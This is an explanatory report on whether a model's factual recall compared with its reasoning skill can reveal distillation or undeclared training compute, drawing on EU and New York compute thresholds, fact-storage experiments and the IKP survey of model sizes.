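# Factual Recall and Reasoning Skill as Evidence of Distillation or Hidden Training Compute

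## What can explain a model that outperforms its declared training

A large language model predicts the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word. Its developer trains it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a body of training text. The model's size is its number of parameters. The count of training tokens includes repeats, so two passes over one trillion tokens count as two trillion. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

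Anyone who has the size and the number of training tokens can estimate the compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four. A model with 30 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and allow developers an error margin of 30%. They also accept an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the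 share of that speed they reached. An outsider rarely has the records for either calculation and has to start from what the developer declares.

A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another example has less than a sixth as many parameters, 600 million, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, using about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.7 times the compute. A test that responds mainly to size could therefore rank these two models in the opposite order from one that responds mainly to total compute.

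Compute is still a useful predictor of ability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that it correlates with both capabilities and risks, and that regulators currently have no better metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. So when a model scores well above others with the same declared compute, the difference needs an explanation.

### Distillation

One possible explanation is that the model was distilled from a better one. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. The two main methods require different kinds of access to the teacher.

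In trace distillation, the teacher writes text, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the developer fine-tunes the student on it as ordinary training data. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has its general abilities.) This requires only the teacher's replies, so a developer can do it through a rival company's paid service. In logit distillation, the developer trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token at each position in a text. If the text continues with "Paris", an ordinary training example contains only that word, while the teacher's probabilities also show how plausible "Lyon" and "Marseille" were. Logit distillation usually requires the teacher's parameters, or an interface that reveals unusually detailed probabilities, and it is simplest when the two models share a vocabulary of tokens.

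Trace distillation is very cheap for the developer of the student. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model above learns from 1 billion tokens of teacher text. That fine-tuning costs 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one two-thousandth of the original training. If the teacher has 300 billion parameters, writing the text costs it about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, since generating a token takes only the prediction step, at two operations per parameter. The large cost lies further back. Training that teacher on 10 trillion tokens would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifty times the whole declared budget of the student. (The figures for the teacher are invented for illustration.)

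### The rival explanations

Better methods or data could explain the model's performance without a teacher model or undeclared training. A developer may filter the training text more carefully or find an architecture that learns more per operation. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal digest, treats data quality, training methods and architecture as separate ways to lower the FLOP needed for a given level of ability, and includes distillation among the training methods. This explanation should probably be the default, because such improvements are common and developers do not always publish them.

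Distillation is the next candidate, with the declared compute correct as far as it goes.

Another possible explanation is hidden compute, meaning training compute that the developer used but did not declare. It comes in two forms that leave different traces. Hidden pretraining means a larger model than declared, or more training tokens. Taking a 30-billion-parameter model past 10²⁵ FLOP just by adding tokens would require about 56 trillion tokens, 28 times the declared 2 trillion. That is a lot but not absurd, given that the Commission's example has 36 trillion. In hidden reinforcement learning, the developer has a trained model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. The model stays the same size and reads little new text about the world, so one would expect it to get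 better at solving problems but not to learn many new facts.

(A high score may also mean that the test questions leaked into the training text. That inflates the measurement without any matching ability, and an inspector should rule it out before reaching for the other explanations.)

These explanations can all be true at once. For example, a developer might train a large model, never release it, distil it into a small one and declare only the small model's training. The small model would then be the product of both distillation and undeclared compute. Proof that it had a teacher would not rule out hidden compute, because the developer may have used that compute to train the teacher. A developer might also distil from another company's model and then run undeclared reinforcement learning. Whether a model was distilled and whether it used hidden compute are therefore separate questions, and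 evidence on one settles the other only with further assumptions.

### How compute rules treat a teacher

The difference matters to regulators because some laws base duties on training compute, and the compute used to train a teacher can be excluded. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer's count should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even if some of that data is later discarded. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But the developer need not count the compute that trained "parent model(s) used in distillation" or generated publicly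 accessible synthetic data. In the illustration above, the student's total would rise from 3.6 × 10²³ to about 3.61 × 10²³ FLOP, and the teacher's 1.8 × 10²⁵ would not count. Undeclared pretraining or reinforcement learning on the student itself would count in full.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommended counting teacher models and cited the Commission's draft guidelines in support, but the final guidelines exempted them. How the exemption applies to developers who distil their own models is somewhat open to dispute. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, and name distillation as a technique that blurs where a model begins and ends. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, interprets them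 as using the original model's compute to decide whether a distilled variant is general-purpose. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the express exemption for parent models. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

New York's frontier AI law at first covered distilled models explicitly, but an amendment left them out. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition in the New York State Assembly's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* also included any model that a developer produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment of 27 March 2026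 removed both the cost threshold and the distillation provision. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. On a plain reading, a developer who fine-tunes an existing model on text from a teacher model must count the existing model's original training run, but not the teacher's.

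So under both regimes, a developer accused of exceeding a threshold could claim in its defence that it distilled the model, and an inspector needs a way to check that claim. The exemption also means that the thresholds can miss risky models. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation and small specialised models improve.

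### Testing what a model recalls

This check compares a model's factual recall with its reasoning skill. Factual recall is the ability to answer factual questions from the parameters alone, without search or documents, and a test of it is called closed-book. The informative questions are about long-tail facts, which appear rarely in training text, because almost any model can answer a question as common as the capital of France.

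SimpleQA, a widely used closed-book test described in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), has 4,326 short questions on subjects from science to television. One is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup (Wout Weghorst). OpenAI hired people to write questions with a single answer that would not change over time, and most questions had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two of its own models, answered falsely. A second person answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions where the two answers matched. A third person then answered 1,000 of these and gave a different answer on 5.6%. Half of those disagreements came from faults in the question and the rest from grading or human errors, so OpenAI estimates the whole set's error rate at about 3%.

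Another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged wrong answer counts as incorrect, while "I don't know" counts as not attempted. OpenAI ran its models without browsing and found that the small ones, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o and o1-preview, which it attributed to smaller models having less world knowledge. The two o1 models, which OpenAI built to spend longer reasoning, also declined to answer more often than the two GPT-4o models. This makes it harder to infer a model's size from its score, because a model can decline a question even when it has learned the answer. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since with 4,326 questions a score near 40% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The selection of questions may matter more, because a set chosen to be difficult for two OpenAI models is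 not quite neutral between them and other developers' models.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a model has to store facts one by one, but can learn a method of reasoning with little training and then apply it everywhere. For example, someone who has learned long division can divide numbers they have never seen, but learning the year one company was founded doesn't tell them when any other company was.

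*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) introduces a test (IKP) that estimates a model's size from its recall of obscure facts, which the model has to store because it can't work them out. The paper treats a fact as an entity, an attribute and a value, and calls the fact incompressible if nobody could derive the value from other facts or from regularities in language. Real facts only approximate this. Storing a founding year as an arbitrary 32-bit number would take 32 bits, but a model that has learned that such years fall roughly between 1500 and 2025 only needs to pick one of about 500, which takes about 9 bits. No general method reduces this further, so 10,000 unrelated founding years take roughly 90,000 bits however well the model reasons. The test's questions about what researchers work on also exclude machine-learning researchers, because a model could guess their field from the conferences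 that appear beside their names.

If this is right, a student that learned from a teacher's worked solutions should reason better than its declared training would suggest but recall only about as many rare facts as its size allows, while a model with hidden pretraining should tend to do better on both. The student has to be compared with models of its own size. A 30-billion-parameter model will almost certainly recall fewer facts than a 300-billion-parameter model, whether or not it was distilled from it, so the gap is not evidence of distillation.

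The hypothesis could fail for several reasons. Teacher text can contain facts as well as methods, especially if the developer asks for them. Hard reasoning questions often require background knowledge, so reasoning scores partly depend on factual recall. Hidden reinforcement learning should also improve reasoning without adding many facts, so it could produce much the same profile as distillation.

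### What the inspector can see

How much the comparison can rule out depends on access to the model. An inspector who has the weights (the parameter values), as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does, can count them and immediately rule out a model larger than the declared one. Extra training tokens and undeclared reinforcement learning remain possible, since neither changes the count.

An inspector who has only an API, an interface that passes questions to the developer's servers and returns the replies, does not know the model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates size from factual recall, but an inspector who relies on that estimate cannot use the same recall score to judge whether recall is normal for that size. The inspector can still compare the estimate with the developer's declared size, if there is one. A mismatch could mean that the model is larger than declared,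 or that the developer packed more facts than usual into each parameter, which is possible only up to the number of facts a parameter can hold.

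## Training experiments on how many facts a model can store

Researchers estimate how many facts a parameter can hold by training models on invented facts. This lets them control how much information the training data contains and how often each fact appears, which nobody knows for web pages.

### Counting stored facts in bits

Suppose the invented facts are founding years again, and the experimenter draws each company's year at random from 500 candidates, so that each costs log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. After training, the experimenter looks up the probability p that the model gives to the right year:

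bits stored = log₂ 500 − log₂ (1/p)

A model that gives the right year a probability of 1 has stored all 9 bits, and one that gives it a probability of a half has stored 8. A model that has only narrowed the choice to 50 equally likely years has stored about 3.3 bits. It would still answer wrongly 49 times out of 50, so a test marked right or wrong would barely detect the information it has stored.

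The experimenter adds up the bits over all the companies and divides by the number of parameters. One training run is not enough, because a model with too few facts to learn has space left over. Experimenters usually repeat the training with more facts, or with smaller models, until the bits per parameter stop rising. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 million parameters could hold about 220,000 founding years, ignoring the bits needed to store the company names.

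### Two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this method to biographies of invented people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They drew all of these at random except the city of work, which follows from the employer. These attributes and the choice of pronoun contain 47.6 bits per person. The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data, which adds about 4 bits per person in a set of ten million people, for a total of about 516 million bits.

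The experiments used models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained from scratch. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training (1,000 "exposures"), storage peaked at slightly above 2 bits per parameter at every model size, and no model exceeded 2.3. Ten million biographies thus need roughly 260 million parameters. Depth, width and the choice among three common architectures made little difference.

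An exposure means meeting a fact once, in any wording. The biographies were reworded from templates each time, so a model could meet a fact 1,000 times without reading the same text twice. Rewording also matters for retrieval, because a model can memorise a sentence without being able to answer a question about it. To check that the models could retrieve the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models could answer these questions, and only those right at the capacity limit lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

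Peak storage fell by roughly half, to about 1 bit per parameter, when models saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that training beyond 1,000 exposures might not increase storage.

Low-quality data did much more damage. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training tokens described 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The model still saw each useful biography 100 times, but it stored about 20 times less information from these biographies than it did without the junk data. More repetition recovered most of this loss. After 1,000 exposures, the model stored only 1.3 times less than it had after 100 exposures without junk. Putting a special marker in front of every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A web address such as wikipedia.org at the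 top of a page could serve the same purpose. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm.

Two honest developers could train models of the same size on the same number of tokens and get very different factual recall, just because one filtered or labelled its data better.

An inspector judging a model's size should also consider quantisation, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits after training to make the model cheaper to run. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, going from 16 bits to 8 had a negligible effect on stored facts, but going to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. A developer could therefore lower a model's factual recall by quantising it heavily, without changing its training. However, Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one quantisation package and suspected that better methods would lose less.

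Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters per token, yet it stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per total parameter than a dense model. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so by this arithmetic such a model can hold nearly nine times as many facts as a dense model trained with the same compute per token. An inspector who predicts factual recall from declared compute alone would find that the model recalls suspiciously many facts.

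### Why another experiment gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings and arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They define memorisation through compression. A model has memorised a text to the extent that someone who has the model can encode that text in fewer bits. But a good model also shortens texts that it has never seen, since it knows grammar and arithmetic, so the definition subtracts what a reference model with the same general knowledge could do:

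memorised bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

For example, a model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" correctly may have memorised the answer or worked it out. Only the first should count.

Random strings contain nothing to work out, so the subtraction is easy. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 such strings, and larger training sets did not increase the total. Repetition mattered here too. With a set of 8 million strings, one of the models was trained on each string only about 256 times and stored little more than half as much as it did from smaller sets.

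The two experiments count different things. Each token of a random string carries 11 bits, and every fraction of a bit by which the model can compress the string counts toward its capacity. In the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and attribute values. The model must also learn the sentence templates and connect each value to the right person across many wordings, but this learning isn't counted. It seems likely to leave less room for the names and values. Neither team ran the other's test, so it is unclear how much of the difference in measured capacity comes from the definition and how much from the models and training. Numerical precision doesn't seem to explain it, since doubling the bits in each parameter from 16 to 32 raised the capacity measured by Morris and colleagues only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

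The 2-bit figure is probably more relevant to factual recall, because answering a closed-book question requires recalling the value that belongs to a name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites both results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to support its size estimates.

### Does capacity grow in proportion to size?

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models on real facts about companies, such as their legal representatives and founding dates, from a table of ten million companies. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could learn with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity grew linearly with the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers per vocabulary token. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million such parameters correctly predicted the capacity of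 one with 308 million.

The effect of repeated epochs, or passes over the facts, followed a different curve:

C = C\* − a·exp(−b·E)

C is the number of facts the model can learn in E epochs, C\* is the limit C approaches, and a and b are fitted constants. With fewer than about 35 epochs of training, the models memorised almost nothing accurately, and the gains levelled off near 1,000 epochs. To test the limit, Lu and colleagues gave a model 10% more facts than C\*. The model still had not learned them all after 3,000 epochs.

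"Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models" also found a linear relationship between model size and the number of facts memorised from Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. By extrapolation, the paper estimates that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters and 100 epochs of training to memorise all of them, or about 67 parameters per fact. This estimate goes far beyond the models tested, which had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the number of parameters needed per fact depends on what the facts are.

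Lu and colleagues also found that their models stored redundant facts inefficiently. A model needed about as much capacity to learn both who runs a company and which company that person runs as to learn two unrelated facts, even though the second follows from the first. Facts learned later also overwrote earlier ones, which could matter for any developer who adds a long stage of training at the end.

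*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the linear relationship, arguing that earlier studies had trained their models too briefly and tuned the training settings too little. Its experiments allowed up to 40,000 exposures and searched much more widely for good settings. They used a one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind almost all large language models. For sets of 45 to 49,920 invented facts, the researchers looked for the narrowest model that could learn all of them. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width.

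This result excludes the embedding table, so it does not show that parameters can hold vastly more facts than previously thought. In these experiments every entity had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts. The largest set of facts contained about 700,000 bits, and the smallest model that learned it had 4,617 parameters outside the table. Those parameters would have had to store about 150 bits each, but they were 32-bit numbers, so most of the information had to be in the table, which contained 99% of the parameters. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest sets, with signs of levelling off.

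Another of their experiments supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, and the required width rose from 6 to 45. The table could no longer hold most of the information, so the rest of the model had to grow. By their own parameter formula, the two models store about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter. The fact experiments therefore agree on roughly 2 bits per parameter, despite very different training. The new study may overturn the finding about wasted space. When some facts followed from others, its thoroughly tuned models needed less width, but this advantage disappeared with the limited tuning of earlier work.

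### Rare and common facts in natural text

Before these storage experiments, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) had examined models trained on ordinary text. It showed that larger models reproduce more of their training text word for word, and that models are more likely to reproduce a passage that appears more often in that text.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. For a question about where Dante was born, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

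People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly at all on those with few, because the first model could not answer those either.

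Accuracy on rare facts rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, and extending the trend suggested that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on them. That estimate is outdated because it came from one family of models, from a time when developers trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and it doesn't account for longer training or better data.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared five training collections and found that largely the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If this still holds, two developers who both train on the web will give their models roughly the same facts in roughly the same order of frequency. That makes it more reasonable to compare their models' recall, though filtering and synthetic data could weaken the comparison.

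Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, separated the effects of model size and data by training eight models on the same Wikipedia text, about 5 billion tokens, and testing them on multiple-choice questions. Of their two LLaMA models, the one with 208 million parameters correctly answered 29.1% of questions about facts that appeared fewer than about 1,000 times, and the one with 360 million answered 32.7%. On more frequent facts, the smaller model did better, with 88.7% against 85.4%. The differences are small and each model had only one training run, but the other three architectures also did better on rare facts at the larger size, an advantage that a test of only common facts would not have shown. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) has since combined model size and topic frequency in a single formula for factual recall.

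### Competition between facts and other text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a model can fail to learn facts it has seen many times if they make up a small share of the training text. They mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into educational web pages and varied the share. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the tokens or less, and started to improve steadily only when the share rose above 30%. Longer training at a 20% share didn't help. Accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, by which point each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

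Lack of space alone cannot explain this, because the biographies contain some 16 million bits, at about 50 bits per person, and 70 million parameters could hold about 140 million. Gu and colleagues explain it as a packing problem. Training favors whatever most reduces the model's overall prediction error, so a small model's capacity goes to common patterns in the web text as long as they reduce error more than the biographies would. As models grow, the patterns left to learn reduce error less, and at some size the biographies become worth storing. The switch can be abrupt. When the biographies' share of the training data was fixed, models below a critical size remembered nearly none of them, and models somewhat above it remembered most.

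This seems to contradict the junk-data experiment, where 1,000 exposures overcame most of the damage. The results probably differ because the junk in that experiment consisted of random facts about people who each appeared less than once on average. The model could not learn these facts, so they slowed its learning without taking up capacity. Web text contains many patterns worth learning, and these would take up capacity.

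The thresholds in these experiments are shares of 20% to 40%, far above the share of any real fact, so one cannot apply them directly to a commercial model. The critical share falls as models grow, roughly as a power law, and Gu and colleagues also confirmed that relation on facts from Wikipedia. They suggest keeping fewer of the facts and repeating them more, or restating them compactly. A developer might well do either, which would raise recall for the chosen facts without more parameters or tokens.

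Gu and colleagues saw similar thresholds for reasoning when they replaced the biographies with exercises on calculating the slope of a line. This is some evidence against the idea that a model always learns a method easily, although a large model would have passed such a threshold long ago.

### Knowledge needs parameters, code needs data

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) compared facts and reasoning at the same training compute, which none of the work above does, using code to stand in for reasoning. They set nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of different sizes at each. The smallest budget, for example, is enough to train a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens or a 200-million-parameter model on 5 billion. For each budget, they found the model size that gave the highest probability to the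 correct answers.

The best models for knowledge questions were larger and trained on fewer tokens than the best models for general text, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more tokens. The researchers first noticed this on one group of test sets, then confirmed it on a second group they had held back.

The difference between knowledge and code could have been a side effect of the training text, of which about 58% was rich in facts and only 20% was code, so Roberts and colleagues retrained models on other mixtures. Increasing the share of either kind of text raised the best model size for the matching skill. But at equal shares, the best size was still larger for knowledge than for code, and the two matched only when there was about 2.1 times as much code as factual text. Roberts and colleagues suspect that code is easier to compress. They could run the mixture tests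 only at the smallest compute budget, and they acknowledge that code may not represent other kinds of reasoning. Still, these results are the most direct support so far for treating factual recall and reasoning as separate measurements.

It also makes distillation harder for an inspector to identify. Compared with a larger model that used the same compute, a small model trained on an enormous number of tokens should be better at code than at facts, even without a teacher. A distilled student would be expected to show the same profile.

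### From invented facts to web text

In all of these designs, the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, and the number of exposures determines how much of that capacity it uses. The capacity figures do not transfer well to web text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the size of its training data. This comparison exaggerates the gap because text is compressible, but the model clearly cannot store everything. Nobody has measured what share of its capacity goes to facts rather than grammar, code or style.

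An inspector also lacks the experimenter's control over how much information each fact contains. A real person's name often hints at a nationality, and a company's name at its industry, so the inspector does not know how many bits a correct answer required. It is also hard to count how often a model saw a fact in training, even with the full training text. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of the documents their method had matched to questions, only a third contained enough information to answer. The experiments that measured bits per parameter used models with at most about half a billion parameters, while the models in a compute dispute may be hundreds of times larger.

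The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, and it suggests that factual recall should reveal a secretly larger model more readily than secretly longer training. A larger model has a higher cap on how many facts it can store, and it starts storing rare facts sooner. Extra tokens only add exposures to facts, which help less as a model approaches its cap and may not help at all with facts that are crowded out by others. An inspector who holds the weights can already rule out a larger model by counting parameters, but would still need to check for longer training, which factual recall is less suited to detect.

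## Surveys of released models: factual recall against size

The storage experiments used small models, mostly trained on invented facts. To test whether recall also follows size in released models, researchers ask many of them the same questions and compare the scores with the parameter counts. Bojie Li of the company Pine AI (not the Li of the biography experiments) published one such survey, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (IKP), in April 2026 and later revised it. The revised version covers 201 models from 27 developers, counting a model twice if Li tested it both with and without extended reasoning.

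### How IKP estimates a model's size

IKP has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote 401 of them, and 97 were added by hand. Another 557 come from Wikidata, and the remaining 345 ask about computer scientists whom Li sampled from publication databases. The three hardest tiers contain only questions from Wikidata and questions about computer scientists. GPT-5 was of little use for these tiers because it can only write questions about facts it can recall. About 82% of its questions ended up in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested.

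Six "landmark" models determine the tier of each question. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. No landmark can answer the questions in tier 7. If a smaller landmark answered a question correctly and a larger one did not, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates.

| Tier | First landmark to know the answer | Example | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
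|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (0.5 billion parameters) | Capital of Norway (Oslo) | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B (7.6 billion) | Composer of the Enigma Variations (Elgar) | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B (32 billion) | Founding year of Hunan Normal University (1938) | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B (235 billion) | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park (1980) | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810) | 22.4 points |
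| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (undisclosed) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia (2006) | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None | What the Bolshaya Khopa river flows into (the Soyana) | 2.2 points |

The last column shows how much accuracy in each tier rises with size among open-weight models. Tiers 3 to 5 account for most of the difference between models. The tiers at either end do little to separate them, because almost every model can name the capital of Norway and almost none can identify where the Bolshaya Khopa ends.

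Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal scores 0. For full credit on a question about a computer scientist, a model must name the person's subfield and a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. It scores half a point if it gets only the subfield right. A model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores.

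Li then fitted a straight line, the size line, to the accuracy A of open-weight models and the logarithm of their size N, in billions of parameters:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

Solving for N gives an estimate for a model of unknown size:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, had an accuracy of 82.6%. The exponent is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 3.67, which gives an estimate of 10^3.67 ≈ 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

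### How well the size line fits

The revised line is fitted to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size explains 91% of the variance in their accuracy (R² = 0.910). Accuracy rises by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, or about 4.8 points for each doubling.

To measure the error of an estimate, Li left out one model at a time, refitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the missing model's size from its accuracy. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. The 90% band runs from about 1/3.2 of the estimate to about 3.2 times the estimate.

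R² can exceed 0.9 despite such a wide band because the models differ in size by a factor of almost 12,000, and a threefold error is small compared with that range. An inspector usually has a narrower question, such as whether a model declared to have 30 billion parameters is really larger. For that size, the line predicts an accuracy of 47.7%, and the band extends up to about 55.7%, the score expected of a model with 96 billion parameters. If the developer had secretly trained a model with 60 billion parameters, its expected score would be about 52.5%, well within the band.

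More questions of the same kind would not improve the size estimates much. With about 190 questions per tier, the sampling error of a model's accuracy is roughly 0.8 points, which changes the size estimate by about 12%. Most of the scatter must therefore come from real differences between models, such as their training data and fine-tuning.

The landmarks introduce some circularity. Li kept only questions on which larger landmarks did at least as well as smaller ones, and five of the six landmarks are also among the models used to fit the line, so part of the rise with size is built in. Leaving a landmark out of the fit doesn't fully solve this, because it still influenced which questions are in the test. However, SimpleQA's questions were not chosen using a series of models of increasing size, and Li found that scores on it also follow size closely, with an R² of 0.904 for the ten open-weight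 models with published scores. Ten models are not many, but this result makes it unlikely that the relationship is mainly due to how Li selected the questions.

### Three estimates of GPT-5.5

In April, the first version of IKP estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis with Li's published code and reported about 1.5 trillion in a post on the forum LessWrong. Li's revision gives 4.7 trillion. All three estimates use essentially the same answers from the model.

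| | First version | Replication | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a wrong answer | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lowest possible tier score | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Questions used | 1,400 | 1,269 | 1,311 |
| GPT-5.5, in trillions of parameters | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 90% band, in trillions | 3.2 to 29.0 | 0.26 to 8.3 | 1.5 to 15.1 |
| Kimi K2.5, in trillions (actual size about 1.0) | 3.1 | 0.68 | 1.4 |

The biggest source of disagreement was the treatment of negative scores. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, to discourage guessing. A small model that answers 5% of a tier correctly, declines 15% and gets 80% wrong should score −75% for that tier, but Li's code raised every negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's text. Small models guess a lot, so this floor raised their scores most. When Benjamin and Lawrence removed it, the average score of models with under 1 billion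 parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for models with over 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

The floor thus made the line flatter, so the same gain in accuracy implied a larger gain in size. Ten extra points of accuracy multiplied the estimated size by about 4.8 with the floor and by about 2.3 without it. This affects GPT-5.5 more than most models because it scored higher than any open-weight model. Its estimate therefore relies on extending the line beyond the data, where an error in the slope changes the estimate most.

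Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. For a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, at least two researchers with the same name had 50 or more citations each. For a Wikidata question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the expected answer was "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. The answer key listed Dan Suciu under programming languages, though most of his cited work is on databases, so a model lost a point for an arguably better answer.

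Li's revision excludes 89 ambiguous questions. This raised R² from 0.900 to 0.910 and changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%, so the questions seem to have mattered less than the floor.

The revision also stopped deducting points for wrong answers, so tier scores can no longer be negative and a floor has no effect. Li chose this rule for its simplicity, although it doesn't fit best. Deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, with the floor, gives an R² of 0.936 and narrows the band to a factor of 2.64. But a penalty gives the analyst something to adjust, and the estimates are sensitive to it. With other combinations of penalty and floor, estimates for GPT-5.5 from the revised data range from 0.97 to 4.9 trillion parameters. The lowest estimate probably deserves less weight because its fit has an R² of only 0.72.

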